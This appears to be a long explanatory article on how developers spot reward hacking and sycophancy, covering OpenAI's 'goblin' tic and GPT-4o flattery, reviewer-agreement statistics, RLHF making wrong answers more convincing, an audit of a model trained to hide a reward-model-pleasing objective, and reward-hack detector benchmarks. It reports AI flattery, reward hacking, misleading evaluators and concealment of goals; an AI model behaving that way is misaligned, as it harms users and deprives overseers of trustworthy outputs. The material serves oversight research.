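The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", since answers that contain it may also be more playful in other ways. A direct test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave everything else unchanged and score the answer again. OpenAI doesn't describe such a test. Training would spread goblins whether the reward favored the word or playfulness in general, but the remedy depends on which it favored. If the reward favored playfulness, it could still encourage some other tic after creature words were removed from the data. OpenAI both filtered the data and removed the reward.

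The reward applied only to Nerdy training, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contain a tic, the tic becomes more common in rollouts, and some of those rollouts become examples for later models to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's example data found many goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy setting but still mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, so the prompt can't fully explain the increase. These findings fit the loop, but they don't show how much of the spread came from reused examples and how much from reinforcement learning itself.

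Throughout the investigation, people noticed something and then tested it with a count. Complaints led to the first count, a second wave of sightings led to the breakdown by personality, and a suspicion about personality training led to the comparison of rewards. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which context could show but the word's frequency could not.

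OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* quotes the instruction as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

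The instruction became public before OpenAI explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post Ethan Mollick wrote the day before the explanation, which assumed that without the instruction the model would "mention goblins a lot". According to Mint, Arena, which runs GPT-5.5 without the instruction, confirmed that the model used more of these words. That is independent evidence of the habit, but only OpenAI has the training data needed to check the cause.

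The two failures are also connected. In its first response to the sycophancy problem, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities, and the goblins came from training one of those personalities.

### Harm, delay and earlier warnings

The goblins did little harm. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* quotes a user who found it hilarious that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins. Sycophancy was far more serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Digital Trends reports that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o by October 2026, but cautions that such associations don't establish that the chatbot caused each incident. The April update was live for only a few days, so it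 can't account for most of this harm. If flattery contributed, the versions before and after that update probably mattered more.

Including the March version also changes how the delays compare. OpenAI began withdrawing the April update within four days, but Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The less flattering GPT-5 didn't arrive until August, about five months later. OpenAI took roughly as long to go from its first goblin count to a public explanation.

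Researchers had understood sycophancy for years, so an evaluation could have detected it before any tester spoke to the model. Nobody would have thought to write an evaluation for the word "goblin", but a program could have found it by comparing how often every word appears in two models' answers. Suppose "goblin" appeared in one of every 10,000 answers from the older model. In 500,000 answers from each model, a 175% rise would take the count from 50 to about 138. That difference is more than six standard errors, large enough to stand out even among tens of thousands of words.

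Shifts in what users ask about would also change how often some words appear, but OpenAI now has a way to control for this. To estimate rates of unsafe content for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. It could use the same pairs of replies to compare word frequencies before release, with the users' questions held constant.

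Word counts would have been less useful for detecting sycophancy. A program can find phrases like "great question", but whether agreement is flattery depends on whether the user was right, which a person or a model has to judge.

OpenAI's two explanations leave its motives open to dispute. Lambert rejects the theory, popular among some of his colleagues, that OpenAI made GPT-4o flattering on purpose. He writes that people who train model behavior at AI companies aren't thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025. Both can be true, because the company could have chosen HH partly for retention even if the people who trained it didn't care about that. Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general goes further in a lawsuit filed in October 2026, accusing OpenAI of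 concealing features that make ChatGPT agreeable in order to keep people using it.

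## How reliable reviewers are

Before OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The weight such a judgment deserves depends on how often reviewers are right. Researchers have compared reviewers' judgments with one another and tested reviewers on answers with known faults.

### Agreement between readers

Stiennon and colleagues checked their labelers by doing some of the same comparisons themselves. Labelers chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and two researchers chose the same summary 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The 4-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so the figures show only that labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

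Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. If both readers choose the first summary half the time, p_e is 0.5. An agreement of 77% then gives a kappa of 0.54, and 73% gives 0.46. These readers were therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

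Agreement is also different from accuracy. Suppose one summary in each pair is better and readers make their mistakes independently. Two readers who each find the better summary 84% of the time will agree 73% of the time. But if the same confident phrasing misleads both readers, they can agree more than 73% of the time while being right less than 84% of the time.

The rates also varied with difficulty. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. On these, the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other about as often. On the easiest comparisons, the most proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time. Someone who follows a training run mostly reads outputs like those in the hardest comparisons, so 65% is the more relevant figure. It corresponds to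 a kappa of only 0.3. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. That figure does not describe two independent readings, because discussion can correct an oversight but can also let one persuasive reader decide both answers.

On comparisons that several labelers had judged, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers slightly, from 72% for a single labeler to 77%. If the labelers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that labelers tended to differ from the researchers on the same comparisons, perhaps because those were hard or because the labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not.

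These labelers were also unusually well prepared. Stiennon and colleagues gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the worst performers. To check whether the labelers' criteria shifted over the months, they included comparisons between an unchanged model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The model's share of wins stayed roughly constant. Anyone who reads outputs throughout a long training run could make the same check by mixing in answers from an old checkpoint.

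Agreement can be much lower on other questions. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) had people and GPT-4 choose one text from each pair with a particular outcome in mind. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for larger groups, was 0.170 between people and 0.219 between people and GPT-4. If both choices were equally common, 0.170 means that two people agreed about 58% of the time. The paper concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human annotators because it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. That is a low standard when people agree so little, since random choices would score about 0, only 0.17 lower.

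### Lopsided labels

Raw agreement is harder to interpret when most answers have the same label, as they do when exploits are rare. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents take shortcuts that researchers planted in machine-learning tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether each run involved reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.872. On one type of task, they agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52.

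Those two numbers imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement on that task. With two labels, this happens when each judge gives the more common label to about 83% of the runs. The judges then agree on most runs because most runs get that label, and the kappa shows how poorly they agree on the rest. The researchers attribute the disagreements to the judges' different thresholds for treating a result as noise.

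They also compared the judges with 31 human annotations, mainly of difficult cases. After removing the unclear ones, they had 25 cases, and each judge matched the human label in 19. The judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, but in five of those the person disagreed with both. Because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, these results don't estimate the judges' usual error rate, but they are a reason to be cautious when two judges agree and no person has read the transcript.

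### Recognizing an exploit and discovering one

In most of these studies, readers knew what to look for. For *Soda-Eval* (2024), GPT-4 listed problems in chatbot conversations, and people then judged whether each problem was real. They accepted 86% on average, but the kappa between annotators was only 0.359. If every annotator accepted 86%, they would agree about 76% of the time by chance, and this kappa would mean they agreed about 85% of the time. They had trouble agreeing on which of GPT-4's findings to reject.

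The annotators also rated whole conversations. After they revised their ratings with GPT-4's help, agreement between them rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation between their scores and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. GPT-4 may have pointed out real faults that the annotators had missed, or they may have deferred to it. Either way, readers who have seen the same list of faults will agree more than readers who have to find the faults themselves.

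*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports one of the few recent results on people reading agents' transcripts. Three software engineers reviewed generated transcripts of coding agents for a dataset called TRACE. They recorded whether each transcript was realistic, whether it contained reward hacking and of what type, and how hard the hacking was to detect. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82, and they accepted about 81% of the transcripts. They rejected more in subjective categories, such as code made needlessly complex to raise a score.

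The engineers knew that they were reviewing examples of reward hacking, and about half of the 517 transcripts in the final dataset contained it. The people who audited the runs of Wang and colleagues also knew what they were checking for. A reader without that knowledge has to decide which of an answer's many features is unusual, so high agreement about a known exploit is weak evidence that the same readers would notice an unknown one.

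Low agreement can be acceptable when the goal is discovery, because only one reader has to notice the exploit. If five people read the same outputs and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing an odd habit, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will, though most of the group will usually see nothing wrong. A developer who acts only on majority verdicts would therefore discard many of the observations most worth following up. A single report still needs a count or a second look before anyone relies on it.

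### Confident wording

Training readers or adding votes does not remove a bias that all the readers share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators gave overall preferences and marked errors. They preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also skewed how many factual errors they perceived.

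The second result matters more for sample inspection. Suppose a developer suspects that preference ratings reward a confident tone and asks the same annotators to count factual errors as a check. If confidence affects the error counts too, the check can seem to confirm ratings that are wrong. Checking answers against a reference source would help, because its facts don't depend on how an answer sounds. The developer could also measure the bias by giving some annotators an answer and others a more hesitant version with the same claims. Any consistent difference in their error counts would come from the wording.

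Hosking and colleagues also found that overall preference scores reflected many kinds of errors but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. They present preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model's answers disproportionately more assertive. If that is right, preference training can make outputs harder to check while raising their ratings. The researchers suggest using trained annotators who have an incentive to be careful, or combining several annotators' judgments.

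### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing. The researchers chose two tasks for which a computer can check correctness. In QuALITY, the model answers a question about a long story and argues for its answer. In APPS, it writes a program. The researchers recruited evaluators from universities and the freelancing site Upwork and gave them between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct.

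The most relevant measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, and the rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

#### Objections to the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the story task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens before the policy received it. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and its answer was usually no. The reward model received only the question, the possible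 answers and the policy's argument, without the story. A policy trained this way has little chance to learn which answer is right, but it can learn to argue persuasively, including by inventing quotations.

When the critics reran the original code, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat, as in the paper. They also noticed that a trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning answered B 88.5% of the time, which the original researchers had not known. Each answer could pass for an ordinary attempt at the question, so someone reading them one at a time might well miss the pattern, whereas counting the letters would have revealed it immediately.

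The critics then gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, switched to a model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but removed most of the story again, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result is therefore fragile, but the critics did not show that the missing text alone had caused it, or which change removed it.

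Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often truncates text, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier research it follows had other help in checking an argument.

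#### What survives

People with a few minutes per answer accepted more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they offer no evidence against this measurement. Their critique does weaken the claim that ordinary preference training produces such a model, at least for the story questions.

The programming result is less affected. The reward there came from running each problem's two easiest tests. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They ran only small checks on this task.

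Even if the training was unrealistic, the measurement shows that a model's outputs can become harder to judge without becoming more accurate, and that a reader's error rate on an early checkpoint may not hold for a later one. Developers who test their readers on answers with known faults should therefore include some answers from the current checkpoint.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The readers in those studies evaluated one answer at a time. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), instead had teams look for the reason behind a model's strange behavior. The Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also began to exploit the other five, which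 suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models favor. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They first looked for anything concerning. They then had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviors with the same cause. A successful report had to attribute the habit to the invented errors the model had read about and identify more than 90% of those errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about them. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics.

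| Team | Access | Working hours | Total researcher hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | 14+ | 70+ | No |

The first three teams all succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of a collection of 4.5 million texts. Someone who read texts at random would have needed about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The teams used tools and hints to decide what to read:

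- Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which internal features became active. One of them led to the documents.
- Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a movie, and followed related features from there.
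- Team 3 used only conversations and the training data. It wrote the start of a supposed private note for the model to continue, sampled hundreds of continuations, and noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the data for these terms when a search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the documents first.

Team 4 noticed many of the symptoms. For example, when the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. But the team identified less than 15% of the behaviors that had the same cause and never found the cause. Marks and colleagues think that, without the training data, the team had too many possible explanations to consider. It could not rule out that the developers had trained the model directly to show each behavior, whereas the other teams could check the training examples.

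The teams also followed false leads. Two of them investigated why the model treated 2025 as the current year, which was a side effect of the invented documents. Others searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model tended to insert. A reader without a definition of the exploit can easily spend time on such oddities, because the output doesn't show which ones matter.

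In a later analysis, Marks and colleagues searched the data for simple terms. "AI model" and "concerning behavior" worked well, though an auditor might not think to try them. Most combinations of words describing one of the model's habits failed. Searching by meaning rather than exact words worked better, and descriptions of a habit often led to the documents. An observation from reading the outputs can be a very useful search query even when it explains nothing.

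The teams in the table differed in more than their access to the data. Team 4 were researchers from outside Anthropic, and the teams varied in size and experience. The organizers made Team 1 a separate team only because one member of a larger group solved the puzzle in 90 minutes, before most of that person's colleagues were awake. The training data was also unusually helpful, since real training data rarely contains documents that explicitly describe what a model is exploiting. On the other hand, most exploits come from models that nobody has trained to conceal them. The result is good evidence that access to the data helped in this case, but four teams are too few to measure how much.

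### False alarms

Readers also flag answers that have nothing wrong with them, and the number of false alarms depends on how rare exploits are. If a share p of answers contains an exploit, and a reader catches a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the clean answers, the share of flags that are right is

sp/[sp + f(1 − p)]

Consider a reader who catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of clean answers, working through 1,000 answers:

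| | Exploits in 2% of answers | Exploits in 20% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an exploit | 20 | 200 |
| Exploits caught | 16 | 160 |
| Clean answers flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 80% |

The reader is equally skilled in both cases. When exploits are rare, there are so many clean answers that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces three times as many flags as the exploits do. A developer who heard that only a quarter of the reader's flags were correct might conclude that the reader was careless, even though the reader had found most of the exploits.

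A second reader can help remove false alarms. If that reader has the same error rates and independently checks the 65 flagged answers from the first column, they will flag about 13 of the 16 exploits and two or three of the 49 clean answers. About 84% of the answers both readers flag are then exploits, but these include only 64% of all exploits. The second check removes fewer false alarms if both readers dislike the same harmless habit.

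If 20% of the high-scoring answers the reader checks contain the exploit, 80% of the reader's flags are correct, even if the exploit is much rarer among all answers.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common an exploit is. In the first column the reader flags 6.5% of answers, more than three times the true rate. Someone who knows the reader's error rates can correct for this with

p = (flag rate − f)/(s − f)

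which gives (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75, or 2%. The correction is sensitive when exploits are rare. If the reader's false-alarm rate were really 4%, the same flags would imply that 3.3% of answers contain an exploit. Comparing two checkpoints is safer, because a constant false-alarm rate inflates both. If the exploit spread from 2% to 20% of answers, this reader's flag rate would rise from 6.5% to 20%.

Published catch rates can be much higher than 80%. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), researchers allowed AI agents to cheat on 16 research tasks and gave the finished submissions to a review panel. The panel caught 93.5% of the 505 submissions that contained reward hacking and missed 33. An automated check of how the submissions ran missed 38. The exploits rated most effective evaded the panel only 0.4% of the time, which suggests that the agents that tried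 hardest to raise their scores left the clearest evidence. But these agents had permission to cheat, and the share of flags that are correct still depends on how many honest submissions a panel rejects.

### Language models as readers

Models can read far more outputs than people can, but most evidence for their reliability comes from exploits that someone has already described. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, for example, used GPT-4 to label hacked answers based on a fixed list of common faults, including irrelevant content, needless refusals and repetition. It then showed that these answers were outliers in its reward model.

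Support for those labels comes from a companion paper, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, in which two experts judged 200 dialogue answers by similar descriptions and reconsidered disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus in 97.5% of cases. Readers can't convert this figure into a kappa without knowing how many answers in the sample were hacked. If 10% were hacked, for example, a labeler who called every answer clean would match the consensus in 90% of cases. The experts and GPT-4 were also looking for the same faults, so both could call a false answer clean if it was concise and relevant.

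For summaries, the researchers used the outliers as labels for hacking rather than GPT-4's judgments, because they considered hacking too difficult to identify with simple instructions. The outlier labels matched the experts in 95% of 200 cases. The same paper reports very similar win rates from different judges. In one comparison of two training methods, GPT-4 chose the first method's answers 51% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50% and the experts 49%. The judges could still have disagreed about individual answers.

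#### A larger test of detectors

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking. For their main test, they took 5,021 examples from six of those datasets and asked six inexpensive models how likely each example was to be reward hacking. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hacked example above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last two columns separate transcripts of agents using tools over many turns from the other examples.

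| Detector | AUROC | Clean examples flagged | Accuracy, multi-turn tool use | Accuracy, other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

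Grok's figures leave out one of the tool-use datasets because its provider withdrew the model before the test was complete.

The datasets contain roughly equal numbers of hacked and clean examples, unlike most training runs. If exploits appeared in 2% of answers and a detector caught 90% of them, fewer than half of its flags would be right, even with Gemini's low false-alarm rate. At the same rate of exploits, only about one in 18 of GPT-5 Nano's flags would be right, even if it caught every exploit. But GPT-5 Nano ranks the examples better than that figure suggests. Much of the problem is that it gives clean examples high suspicion scores, so a stricter threshold would remove some of the false alarms.

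The four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on multi-turn tool use than on the other transcripts, and the share of exploits they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano did better on the tool-use transcripts. These come from TRACE and from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts by the research organization METR. They are longer than the others and differ in exploit types and labelers, so Quan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to tool use alone.

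The results on padding and other style exploits are closer to preference training. The four stronger detectors in this part of the test classified 91% to 95% of the examples correctly. However, the largest dataset consists of short tasks whose prompts state how the answer will be scored, such as a recommendation letter that earns points for positive words. This makes it easy for a detector to connect a letter full of superlatives to the scoring rule. In an ordinary run, the developer doesn't know what the reward model overrates, so the detector can't be given that information.

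Quan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect reward hacking. Its AUROC reached 0.997 when the training data included other examples from the same datasets as the test. When they held out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC averaged 0.895, up from 0.859 before training. But on the held-out dataset with the stated scoring rules, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729.
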